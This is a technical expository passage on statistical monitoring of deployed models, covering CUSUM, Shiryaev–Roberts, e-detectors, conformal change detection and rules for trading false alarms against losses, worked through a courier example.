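where |θ\*| is the length of the parameter vector, d is the number of features, B is the largest absolute value any feature takes and σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve. With two features, and with B, σ and |θ\*| all equal to 1, the bound is about 17 after 1,000 steps and 21 after 10,000. The evidence from a good bet grows in proportion to T, so the regret matters less and less for very small α.

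The bound holds on every possible record, even if the environment follows no fixed law. But it compares the mixture only with linear monitors that use the same features. If the features leave out the direction of the wind, even the best of these monitors may gain nothing. The bound also grows in proportion to d, so including every feature one can think of would slow the monitor down.

### The test on 925 cases

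Kurečka and colleagues tested their design on 18 Markov chains from the PRISM benchmarks and five gridworlds. For each Markov chain they altered the model in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities or adding noise. In the gridworlds they left the wind out of the model. They tested each model in its exact form and with four tolerances. Including the unaltered chains, this gave 925 cases, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each.

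In all 148 cases where the model was correct, or correct within its tolerance, each monitor raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs, as the theory guarantees.

The detection comparison excludes the 90 cases with unaltered models and counts only the 210,221 runs in which a reference monitor with the true probabilities raised an alarm. The mixture of linear monitors, which uses only features of the predicted probabilities, missed 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the transition-wise monitor. These shares understate how often a wrong model goes unnoticed, because they leave out runs with too little evidence for even the reference monitor to raise an alarm.

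The mixture was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of the runs and slower in 11.6%. It was faster than the transition-wise monitor in 20.4% and slower in 12.0%, and most other runs were ties. The transition-wise monitor did well when the environment was small, when the agent kept returning to the same states, or when the true probabilities were nearly equal.

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of construction. For the score-based monitor, projection was faster than scaling in 77.2% of the runs and slower in 5.0%, but scaling detected the error in more runs overall. For the mixture, the two constructions performed almost identically.

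Coordinates made a much larger difference in the gridworlds. The mixture with coordinates detected nearly twice as many runs as the mixture without them, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise one. When both monitors in a comparison raised an alarm, the one with coordinates was typically at least about three times as fast. The test by Sethi and colleagues detected none of these runs. It is optimal in the limit of very small α, but that guarantee is of little use if the agent seldom visits the same state twice.

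The gridworlds favoured the coordinate monitor, because the wind blew in the same direction with the same strength everywhere. If a few scattered cells had each been slippery in a different way, the coordinate monitor would have detected little, and a transition-wise monitor could have found the error after enough visits. A designer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect can divide the initial wealth equally between the two monitors. In the windy line world, this would delay the coordinate monitor's alarm by about 40 steps.

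### Watching a safety guarantee instead of the model

A monitor can also test only the part of the model that a safety guarantee depends on. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for proofs based on a certificate, a function of the system's state that must fall by a certain amount on average at each step. In the paper's example, a robot approaches a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time. Its distance from the target should therefore fall by an average of 0.005 per step, which proves that it will eventually arrive. The monitor bets that the distance falls more slowly than this. If the robot slips less often than the model predicts, the model is wrong but the proof still holds, so no alarm is needed.

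Errors can cancel here too. If slips are more frequent on a slope that covers part of the route, the required decrease may fail on the slope but still hold on average over the whole route. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore let the monitor set its stakes mainly by what happened in nearby states. In simulated control systems, this version raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for a version that weighted all past observations equally. For one building whose heating had weakened by 8%, the first version detected the violation in all 50 runs and the second in none.

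The best cutoff distance for counting a state as nearby depends on the system. Dividing the wealth among five distances was often only slightly worse than using the best one, but it didn't help much with small errors. When a controller's corrections were 5% too weak, the required decrease failed at every step, yet each version of the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. When the corrections were 20% too weak, every version raised an alarm in all 50 runs, with median delays between 1,300 and 2,300 observations.

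## Detecting a model that was right and has become wrong

Nearly all the calculations so far assume that the courier's model is wrong from the first job. Suppose instead that the true success rate is 0.9 for the first 1,000 jobs, as the model predicts, and then falls to 0.8 because a bridge has closed. With α at 1%, the monitor that bets on 0.8 takes about 104 jobs on average to detect a rate that was 0.8 from the start. Counting from the drop, it takes about nine times as long to detect the change.

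The reason is that the monitor loses money while the model is correct. A success changes its log-wealth by −0.118 and a failure by +0.693, so at a success rate of 0.9 the average change per job is

0.9 × (−0.1178) + 0.1 × 0.6931 ≈ −0.0367.

After 1,000 jobs, log-wealth is about −36.7. The alarm goes off at 4.6, so log-wealth has to rise by 41.3. It gains an average of 0.0444 per job, so this takes about 930 jobs. By then the courier has lost about 370. If the bridge had closed after 10,000 jobs, the alarm would have gone off about 8,400 jobs after the closure.

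After about 20,000 correct predictions, the monitor's wealth would fall below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation with smaller bets in which this problem appeared shortly before the 200,000th observation.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician Ewan Page proposed a simple remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up the same log-likelihood ratios but returns to zero whenever the sum turns negative. If zₙ is the increment from the nth outcome, the recursion is

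Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ), with C₀ = 0.

The table follows eight jobs after the first 1,000, assuming that the CUSUM happens to be at zero when they begin.

| Job | Outcome | Log-wealth of the plain test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | success | −36.81 | 0 |
| 1,002 | success | −36.93 | 0 |
| 1,003 | failure | −36.23 | 0.693 |
| 1,004 | success | −36.35 | 0.575 |
| 1,005 | success | −36.47 | 0.458 |
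| 1,006 | failure | −35.77 | 1.151 |
| 1,007 | success | −35.89 | 1.033 |
| 1,008 | failure | −35.20 | 1.726 |

Each failure changes both columns in the same way, but the plain test still includes the losses from the first 1,000 jobs. The CUSUM stays at zero through the two successes at the start because it cannot go below zero. After a single failure, six successes bring it back to zero.

The CUSUM equals the largest gain a monitor could have made by starting to bet at some earlier job and continuing until now. In the table, the best starting point is job 1,003. Running a separate test from every possible starting point would find the same gain, but the recursion stores only one number.

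### Average run length and delay

The CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1, even if the success rate stays at 0.9 forever, because chance will produce enough failures close together to push the sum over any threshold. Its users therefore control the average run length, γ, which is the expected number of outcomes before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

If the model is correct, setting the threshold b to ln γ makes the average run length at least γ. To show this, *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) divides the CUSUM's path into cycles. Each cycle begins at zero and ends when the sum falls below zero or reaches b. Within a cycle, the monitor is an ordinary one that starts with a wealth of 1, so the probability that its wealth reaches eᵇ before the cycle ends is at most e⁻ᵇ. Reaching the threshold therefore takes at least eᵇ cycles on average,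 and since every cycle lasts at least one job, the average run length is at least eᵇ = γ.

Once the change has happened, the sum rises by the KL divergence per job on average, so the delay is roughly

ln γ / (KL divergence).

For γ = 10,000, the courier's threshold is 9.21, and the delay is about 9.21/0.0444, or 207 jobs, at a cost of about 83. Each tenfold increase in γ adds about 52 jobs. The delay is longest if the sum is at zero when the change comes, and a long record of good predictions can't make it any longer.

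The bound on the run length is very loose for this courier. Most cycles end after one job, but the few that rise above zero last much longer, and the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Wang and Xie also derive a more exact approximation, which gives an average run length of about 370,000 jobs at this threshold. The owner could lower the threshold to about 5.6, which would reduce the average run length to about 10,000 jobs and the delay to about 110. The owner can calculate this lower threshold because the courier's model gives the exact distribution of outcomes before the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, warn that when the earlier distribution is not known exactly, such a threshold is difficult to compute, and ln γ may be the only safe choice.

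### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

To call a detector the best possible, we need a measure of delay that doesn't depend on when the change happens. Gary Lorden proposed one in 1971, in what *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes as the first minimax theory of change detection. His measure is the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time and follows the worst possible outcomes. For the courier's CUSUM, the worst outcomes are those that leave the sum at zero just before the change.

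Lorden proved that, as γ grows, no detector with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case delay much below ln γ divided by the KL divergence. Page's CUSUM attains this bound. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), George Moustakides showed in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any γ of at least 1, not only as γ grows. Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure in 1985, which averages over the outcomes before the change and takes the worst case only over its timing. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) covers the problem under both measures.

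The classical theorems assume independent outcomes and a designer who knows the distributions before and after the change. The courier's owner knows the earlier distribution from the model but has to guess the later one. If the rate falls to 0.7, a CUSUM designed for 0.8 needs about 73 jobs to detect the change at a threshold of 9.21, compared with about 60 for one designed for 0.7. If the rate falls only to 0.86, the average increment stays slightly negative, so the sum reaches the threshold only by chance, though more often than before the change. Missing this change does little harm, because the courier still makes a small profit at 0.86.

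Lorden's measure also treats the change as permanent. A courier whose success rate falls to 0.8 for 50 jobs and then recovers would lose about 20, while the CUSUM would rise by only about 2.2 on average. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues that the usual criteria may not suit short changes when detecting them too late is as bad as missing them.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

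The CUSUM uses only the best starting point. Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed an alternative in the 1960s that adds up the wealth from all of them. Its recursion is

Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1), with R₀ = 0,

where Lₙ is the likelihood ratio, 2 after a failure and 0.889 after a success. One can think of a backer who gives the monitor one new unit of money before each job, which the monitor bets together with everything it already has. If R starts at zero, it reaches about 28 after the eight jobs in the table. The CUSUM's best single starting point has a wealth of e^1.726, or about 5.6.

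At the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic always raises the alarm at least as early as the CUSUM, because a sum of positive numbers is never smaller than its largest term. With a threshold of 10,000, it gives the courier an average run length of about 13,000 jobs and a delay of roughly 125 jobs. If the owner can tune both thresholds to give an average run length of exactly 10,000, the CUSUM is slightly faster in Lorden's worst case, with a delay of about 110 jobs compared with 120. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal under a different measure, the integral expected delay. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the threshold has to come from the general guarantee, because the CUSUM is then slower than necessary.

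### E-detectors

The backer also explains why the run length is controlled, even if nobody can write down a likelihood ratio. If the model is correct, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The monitor's expected total when it stops is therefore at most the amount the backer has paid in, which is one unit per job. If the monitor stops when the total reaches γ, then

γ ≤ expected total at the alarm ≤ expected number of jobs until the alarm.

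The average run length is at least γ. Shin and colleagues call a non-negative process an e-detector if, under every distribution allowed before the change and for any stopping rule, its expected value at stopping is at most the expected number of outcomes seen by then. They build one by starting a new e-process at each outcome and combining them. Adding the e-processes generalises the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and taking the largest generalises the CUSUM.

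This lets the owner give the courier's model a tolerance. Suppose any success rate of at least 6/7 is acceptable, and the rate may vary from job to job within that range. Each new account can use the earlier bet for this tolerance, which pays 0.933 after a success and 1.4 after a failure. For γ = 10,000, a fall to 0.8 then takes about 760 jobs to detect. The exact test needs only 207, so the tolerance again slows detection.

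The owner also doesn't need to know the rate after the change. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the owner can run three, with bets on 0.85, 0.8 and 0.6, and average their values. If the true rate becomes 0.8, the average is at least a third of the value of the detector that bets on 0.8, which delays the alarm by at most about 25 jobs. Using the highest of the three values instead would not, in general, preserve the guarantee.

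Shin and colleagues also bound the delay itself. If outcomes after the change are independent and identically distributed, the worst-case average delay is at most

ln γ / g + v/g² + 1,

where g is the bet's growth rate after the change and v is the variance of its log-payoff. With the courier's original bet on 0.8, this gives 262 jobs for γ = 10,000. The guarantee on run length needs no such assumption of independence.

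They tested the detector on real data from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They used it to look for a rise in the team's average point difference per game, from at most −1 to above 1. They assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team. A conventional CUSUM would have needed a distribution for the scores, which varied considerably from season to season.

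### Choosing which false alarms to limit

An owner who wants the chance of ever raising a false alarm to stay below α can still use new starting points, but they must share a fixed budget. The monitor divides one unit among infinitely many accounts at the outset, instead of receiving a new unit before each job. The kth account waits until job k to start betting. Ville's inequality applies to the total, as it does to other mixtures of bets. The initial stakes must add up to at most 1, so accounts that start later must generally start with less.

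Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend stakes of

1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k),

which add up to exactly 1 and shrink only slightly faster than 1/k. The first account gets 0.24, while the one that starts at job 1,001 gets about 0.00002. The table applies these stakes to the courier's bet on 0.8 and compares the approximate delays.

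| Change happens after | Plain test, α = 1% | Divided stakes, α = 1% | CUSUM, γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 jobs | 104 | 136 | 207 |
| 1,000 jobs | 930 | 346 | 207 |
| 10,000 jobs | 8,400 | 411 | 207 |
| 1,000,000 jobs | 826,000 | 533 | 207 |

Dividing the stakes removes most of the plain test's delay, but the delay still grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this growth is unavoidable to first order in the setting they study. The worst-case delay over all possible times of change is therefore infinite.

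The CUSUM has a constant delay because its design allows false alarms. At an average run length of 10,000 jobs, a courier that does a million jobs could cause about 100 false alarms if the owner restarts the monitor after each one. A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so it can't also have some chance of never raising one.

The length of a single run can also differ widely from the average. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure 100,000 times on data with no change, with a target average of one million observations before a false alarm. The actual mean was 1.125 million, above the target because the statistic jumps past its threshold. The standard deviation was almost as large, and a quarter of the alarms came before observation 320,000.

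An agent with a limited working life can compromise by choosing γ to limit its chance of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that with their e-detectors, the probability of a false alarm within the first m outcomes is at most m/γ. The same argument applies to the courier, so if it will do 10,000 jobs and its owner accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, γ = 1,000,000 is sufficient. The CUSUM then takes about 311 jobs to detect the fall to 0.8, whether it comes early or late. This is quicker than dividing the stakes unless the change comes within roughly the first few hundred jobs. Where a false alarm only means that a person checks the road map, a much smaller γ may be better, depending on how much work a check takes and how much harm comes from continuing with a wrong model.

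### When the earlier distribution is unknown

The courier's model predicts a success rate of 0.9, so the monitor can use that as the expected rate before the change. Other parts of the agent's experience may have no trustworthy prediction. For instance, the owner may not know how delivery delays are distributed but still want to know if the distribution has changed.

Conformal test martingales can detect this using the method described earlier, in which the monitor bets only on the rank of each new observation among all those so far. The method assumes that the observations are exchangeable until the change, but assumes nothing else about their distribution. Vovk and colleagues proposed using it to decide when to retrain a prediction algorithm. They trained several algorithms to predict the quality of white wines, ran the monitor on 1,000 further white wines, and then switched to red ones.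 The monitor ranked each wine by the algorithm's prediction error.

With a neural network as the algorithm, the plain test (threshold 100) detected the switch after a median of 55 red wines, the conformal CUSUM procedure (threshold 10,000) after 55, and the conformal Shiryaev–Roberts procedure (threshold 1,000,000) after 51. The plain test was not yet at a disadvantage, because its cautious bets lose only about 98% of its wealth over 1,000 observations. But after a million observations without a change, its median wealth was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

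The choice of what to rank mattered far more than the choice of procedure. When the monitor ranked wines by the size of the error and ignored its direction, the plain test's median delay rose from 55 to 88 for the neural network and from 156 to 720 for a support vector machine. In some of these runs, wealth eventually stopped growing because red wines had become so common in the record that a new one no longer had an unusual rank. A monitor of this kind can therefore fail to detect a change if its early bets are too small.

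Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found a further weakness in the conformal CUSUM. Suppose a monitor divides its money between an account that bets heavily on high ranks and another that bets lightly on low ranks. Before the change, the first account loses money faster, so after a long time almost all the remaining money is in the second. If the change then produces high ranks, most of the money is bet on low ones. Measuring the gain since some later starting point doesn't restore the original division. In their example, the delay grows at least in proportion to the square root of γ instead of its logarithm. To fix this, they restart both accounts with fresh shares at every possible starting point, and learn from recent ranks how to order new observations. They prove that the resulting delay is approximately ln γ divided by the KL divergence, as it would be if both distributions were known.

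This guarantee applies only if the change comes late enough. Any detector has to learn what was normal from the observations before the change, and waiting longer afterwards doesn't add to them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if the change comes after a fixed number of observations, no detector with a bounded false-alarm probability is certain to detect every possible change. For example, if deliveries slow down after the third job, the record looks almost the same as if they had always been slow.

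### Comparing the beginning of the record with the end

Another approach estimates a quantity and checks whether early and recent estimates agree. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses the confidence sequences described earlier, which contain the true value at all times with a stated probability. For the courier, a forward sequence estimates the success rate from the first job onwards. After each new job, the monitor also builds a backward sequence, from the latest job back to the first. It raises the alarm when the two sequences have no success rate in common.

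If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. The detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the size of the change, and a long record before the change doesn't increase it. A single forward sequence would react more slowly as the record grows, because recent jobs would make up a smaller share of its estimate. In one simulated run, the mean of normally distributed observations rose by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, and the monitor raised the alarm at observation 1,264. The monitor can also estimate when the change happened and how large it was, which helps the owner decide which part of the record to discard.

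Backward sequences usually require independent observations, because most methods for constructing a confidence sequence predict each outcome from those before it. Such predictions don't generally remain valid when the order is reversed. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), Shekhar and Ramdas avoid the problem by starting a new forward sequence at every observation and raising the alarm when no single value lies in all of them. Their method allows dependent observations and improves the bound on the average run length to 1/α. The method generalises Lorden's idea of starting a new test with each observation and stopping as soon as any test rejects the original distribution.

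These methods detect only changes, so they can't replace a test of the model. If the courier's success rate has been 0.8 since its first job, its outcomes are exchangeable and its early and recent success rates agree, even though the model has been wrong all along. An owner who doesn't know whether the model was right at the start needs a monitor that uses the model's predictions.

### Gradual drift and limited memory

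A model can also become wrong gradually, as when a courier's tyres wear out. Suppose the courier's success rate falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.8 over 1,000 jobs. A CUSUM designed to detect a rate of 0.8 has a negative average increment until the rate drops below 0.855, about 450 jobs after the drift begins. From then on, the average increments alone would take it to a threshold of 9.21 in about 480 jobs, though chance clusters of failures usually trigger the alarm sooner. If the drift were ten times slower, these two periods would last about 4,500 and 1,500 jobs. The CUSUM is still useful here, but its optimality theorems no longer apply, because they assume one abrupt change between two fixed distributions. An e-detector with a tolerance is better suited to drift. Its guarantee holds while the rate varies within the acceptable range, and it starts to gain evidence on average only after the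 rate has left that range by a sufficient margin. Experiments described later test such methods on drifting sensors.

Many monitors handle an unknown or changing error by using only a window of recent outcomes. The oldest are the control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories in the 1920s. In their simplest form, these charts raise an alarm when the average of the last w measurements is too far from normal. Windowed monitors need little memory and no model of the error, but they cannot accumulate evidence over more than w outcomes.

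The generalised likelihood ratio procedure searches over every possible starting point and every possible rate after the change. The computation usually grows with the length of the record, so in practice the procedure searches only a window of recent observations. Wang and Xie report that a window of at least ln γ divided by the smallest KL divergence of interest preserves the procedure's optimality for large γ. For γ = 10,000, the courier's owner would need a window of about 207 jobs to look for a fall to 0.8, and about 750 to look for a fall to 0.85. A shorter window could miss the smaller change for a very long time.

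A windowed version of the CUSUM needs less memory. It estimates the new success rate from the last w jobs, uses that estimate to bet on the next job, and updates the running sum with the result, using the usual recursion. The sum already includes the older evidence, so the window only has to be long enough to give a reasonable estimate. The best window length grows in proportion to the square root of ln γ, rather than ln γ.

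## Weighing false alarms against continued loss

So far the courier's owner has picked α = 1% or γ = 10,000 without giving a reason. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 52 jobs to the delay. Whether this is worth it depends on what a false alarm costs and how much the courier loses while its model is wrong.

### Shiryaev's cost problem

Albert Shiryaev combined the two costs in a single formula in 1963. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, state his problem plainly. At each step there is a fixed small probability that the change happens, if it hasn't happened already. An alarm before the change costs 1, and a later alarm costs c for each step of delay. The best monitor minimises

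(probability of an alarm before the change) + c × (expected delay),

where the delay counts as zero if the alarm comes first.

Shiryaev proved that the best monitor tracks the posterior probability that the change has happened, and stops when this probability crosses a threshold. Suppose the courier's success rate has a one in 10,000 chance per job of falling from 0.9 to 0.8, and the posterior probability that it has fallen is 5%. This probability rises slightly before the next job, because the rate may fall then. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by the usual likelihood ratio, so a failure raises the probability to about 9.5% and a success lowers it to about 4.5%.

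*Quickest Change Detection* explains why a single threshold is enough. The expected loss from stopping now is proportional to the probability that nothing has changed, so plotted against the posterior probability of a change, it is a straight line that falls to zero at certainty. The expected loss from waiting is a concave curve that is above the line at certainty, where waiting only adds delay. Such a curve can rise above the line only once, and the crossing point is the threshold. The threshold also limits false alarms directly, since stopping at a posterior of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026).

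A posterior compares only the listed possibilities, so if the rate fell to 0.7, the monitor would assign a high probability to a change to 0.8.

### A rule for α

Finding the exact threshold usually requires numerical work, but the approximate detection times from earlier sections lead to simple rules. Let L be the loss per job under the wrong model, K the growth rate of the monitor's bets and F the cost of a false alarm. After an alarm, the owner pauses the courier for 100 jobs to check its model. If the model was right, the owner gives up a profit of 0.3 per job during the pause, so F = 30.

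Suppose the model is wrong from the start with probability p, and otherwise right forever. If it is right, the monitor raises a false alarm with a probability of about α. If it is wrong, the alarm takes about ln(1/α)/K jobs. The expected cost is therefore

(1 − p) × α × F + p × L × ln(1/α)/K.

Raising α makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, at

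α = pL/((1 − p)KF).

If the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 0.8, the best α is 0.05 × 0.4/(0.95 × 0.0444 × 30), or about 0.016. With this α, the loss before the alarm is about 37 if the model is wrong, and the expected loss over both cases is 2.3. *Asymptotically optimal multistage tests of simple hypotheses* (2007) evaluates tests with the same kind of sum, adding a loss per observation under one hypothesis to a loss for stopping under the other.

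This rule also amounts to a threshold on the posterior probability that the model is wrong. The odds that it is wrong start at p/(1 − p), and by the time of the alarm the monitor's wealth has multiplied them by 1/α. With the best α, the odds at the alarm are KF/L, whatever p is. For the courier they are 3.3 to 1, so the owner should stop the courier once its model is about 77% likely to be wrong. If p is smaller, it takes more evidence to reach that threshold.

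The owner doesn't need to know p precisely. An owner who estimated p at 0.5% when it was really 5% would set α to 0.15%, and the expected cost would rise from 2.3 to 3.0. With an α of 5%, the expected cost would be 2.8.

### A rule for γ

Now suppose the model starts out right and changes arrive at a rate of r per job. After each alarm, the owner checks the model, repairs it if necessary and sends the courier back to work. False alarms then cost F/γ per job, and each change costs L for every job of delay, so the average cost per job is about

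F/γ + r × L × ln γ/K.

This is lowest at

γ = FK/(rL).

With one change per 10,000 jobs, the best γ is about 33,000. The detection delay is then about 235 jobs, which costs the courier 94, while false alarms cost about 9 over 10,000 jobs. At the best γ, delays always cost ln γ times as much as false alarms, which is about ten times here, so γ is too low if the two costs are equal.

*Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) derives the same value as a threshold for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. It also shows that when delay causes very little loss compared with a false alarm, the best posterior odds for stopping are approximately KF/L, the value from the rule for α.

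Under Shiryaev's own formula, the courier would minimize costs by stopping at the slightest suspicion, because the formula ends at the first alarm and leaves out the courier's earnings. Stopping before the first job would cost 30, the cost of one false alarm, while waiting for a change and then taking 235 jobs to detect it would cost 94. The rule for γ avoids this problem because the courier goes back to work after a false alarm and faces the same risk of a change again. Pollak and Tartakovsky study monitors that restart in this way and may raise many false alarms before a distant change. They prove that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure then has the shortest average detection delay for a given average run length.

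### Where the rules fail

Both rules rely on first-order approximations, which are accurate only when false alarms are rare. In simulations reported in *Quickest Change Detection*, the mean of normally distributed observations rose by one standard deviation. With a false-alarm probability of 12%, detection took about 7 observations on average, whereas the first-order formula gives 4. With a probability of about six in a million, detection took 28 and the formula gives 24.

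The approximation is worse when the penalty for delay is large. In *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, Liang (2026) computed Shiryaev's threshold numerically for a continuously observed signal. When the penalty for a unit of delay was half that for a false alarm, the best monitor stopped at a posterior probability of 0.17. When it was five times as large as that for a false alarm, the best monitor stopped at 0.011. The first-order formula gives about 0.52 and 0.10, so a monitor that followed it would wait too long. The courier's case is milder, since its penalty for one job of delay is only a seventy-fifth of that for a false alarm.

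Setting the CUSUM's threshold to ln γ causes a larger error for the courier. Under the more exact approximation described earlier, a threshold of about 6.8 gives an average run length of 33,000 jobs. Using that threshold cuts the delay from 235 jobs to roughly 135, and the loss from 94 to about 55.

The rules also assume that the owner knows K, which depends on both the true rate and the bet. Spreading the money over several bets adds a roughly fixed number of jobs to the delay, so the best α hardly changes. But if none of the monitor's bets grow under the true rate, ln(1/α)/K is meaningless and the alarm may never come.

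The loss per job may not stay constant either. Customers might forgive a week of failures but cancel their contracts after a month. Suppose the total loss is 0.004 times the square of the delay in jobs. After 100 jobs it equals the courier's usual loss of 40, but after 200 jobs it is 160 instead of 80. The best γ then falls from 33,000 to about 8,200. Liang proves that if each further moment of delay adds at least as much loss under one penalty as under another, the best monitor stops no later under the first. When the penalty isn't proportional to the delay, the posterior probability of a change is no longer enough to decide when to stop, because the added loss from waiting longer depends on how long ago the change happened. The monitor must keep track of that as well.

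### Middling errors cost the most

The loss before an alarm depends on the size of the error. The table assumes α = 1% and a monitor that makes the best bet for each true rate.

| True success rate | Loss per job | Jobs until the alarm | Loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.12 | 267 | 32.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 104 | 41.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.10 | 30 | 33.0 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 9 | 22.5 |

A courier that fails half the time loses about six times as much per job as one with a success rate of 0.8, but the monitor detects it more than eleven times as fast. The loss per job is proportional to the distance between the true rate and the break-even rate of 6/7. Evidence accumulates at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the true rate and the model's 0.9, so for large errors this rate increases faster than the loss per job. When the true rate is just below 6/7, detection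 is slow but each job loses almost nothing. The total loss before detection is largest at a true rate of about 0.805, close to the one in the running example.

Small errors cost the courier little here only because its model predicts a comfortable profit. If the model had predicted a rate of exactly 6/7, the break-even rate, the smallest errors would cost the most. A true rate of 0.85 would cost the courier just 0.05 per job, but the monitor would need about 22,000 jobs to detect the error, and by then the courier would have lost about 1,100. An agent that often takes actions it expects barely to pay off can therefore lose a lot to errors that are very hard to detect.

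### When no threshold helps

These calculations assume that the agent can keep losing for a while. Suppose the courier has only 20 in the bank. At a true rate of 0.8, this lasts for about 50 jobs, but at α = 1% the alarm takes about 104. To expect an alarm within 50 jobs, the owner would have to accept an α of about 11%. To expect one within 10 jobs, the owner would have to accept about 64%, and an alarm would then be very weak evidence that the model is wrong.

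*Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* proves that as the permitted false-alarm probability α shrinks, any monitor's chance of detecting a change much sooner than ln(1/α)/K steps after it happens goes to zero. This minimum delay is somewhat shorter if changes are common enough for the prior to be informative. If ruin comes sooner than that, a cleverer monitor won't solve the problem, and the owner has to reduce the stakes, find observations that carry more evidence per step, or accept frequent false alarms.

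In the extreme case, a single failure is ruinous for the agent. Until the first failure, the courier's record is an unbroken run of successes whether its true success rate is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. A monitor that tracks only successes and failures can therefore stop the courier before the first failure only by setting a fixed limit on the number of jobs, and the owner could set that limit without a monitor. The monitor can help only if it also tracks something that changes before the failure, such as near misses or growing delays. Otherwise the agent has to protect itself through its choice of actions, for example by refusing any job whose failure would be ruinous unless the job is safe under every plausible model.

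### Testing for harm instead of for error

An alarm about a harmless error also means a pause for the owner. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a monitor should ignore benign changes, which hardly affect a model's performance. One of their examples is a classifier for two groups of points that lie far apart. If the share of points in one group falls from 70% to 30%, the classifier still separates the groups well, but a test that looks for any change would raise an alarm.

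Their monitor tracks the model's risk, which is its expected loss on a measure the user chooses, such as the share of wrong answers. Before deployment, the user estimates the risk on a sample with known answers and calculates an upper confidence bound. During deployment, the monitor updates a lower confidence bound on the current risk as true answers arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so if the two bounds fail with probabilities that add up to δ, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

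The method requires a bounded loss and at least some true answers, though these may arrive late. It doesn't require a model of how the world might change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* addresses the case where few true answers are available.

In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas made the two groups overlap and used the best classifier for data in which 25% of points belong to the first group. This classifier is wrong about 13% of the time. Its error rate drops to about 9% if the first group's share falls to 10%, and reaches about 30% if the share rises to 90%. If an increase of five percentage points in the error rate is tolerated, the change becomes harmful at a share of about 44%. The monitor had 1,000 data points from before the change and up to 2,000 from after it. It detected harmful changes most often, and with the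 fewest observations, when it calculated its bounds by betting. Bounds that ignored how much the losses varied were much weaker.

They also tested image classifiers. A small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits received images that were blurred, shifted or overlaid with a zigzag line. The monitor checked for a ten-point rise in the error rate, over 50 runs for each kind of image. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, though people would probably find the shifted digits the easiest to read. In another test, a network gave each photograph a set of possible labels, which was tuned to contain the right label at least 90% of the time. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently reduced this coverage by more than five points. Fog did less harm when the network gave larger sets. So whether a change is harmful depends on how people use the model, and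 can be hard to judge by looking at the data.

The monitor tests the average risk since deployment, which can delay the alarm if the world keeps changing. In another simulation, the first group's share started at 25% and rose by ten points after every 200 observations. The monitor consistently detected the harm, but the average error rate passed the tolerance only after about 950 observations, whereas the classifier's current error rate passed it after 400. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor a risk that changes over time, and acknowledges that such methods can give only limited assurance of safety without assumptions about future shifts.

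Testing for harm also increases the losses before an alarm when an error is harmful. If the courier's owner bets only against success rates of 6/7 or more, these losses rise from between 22 and 42 to about 475, 152, 63 and 32 for the four rates in the table. The increase is greatest for small harms.

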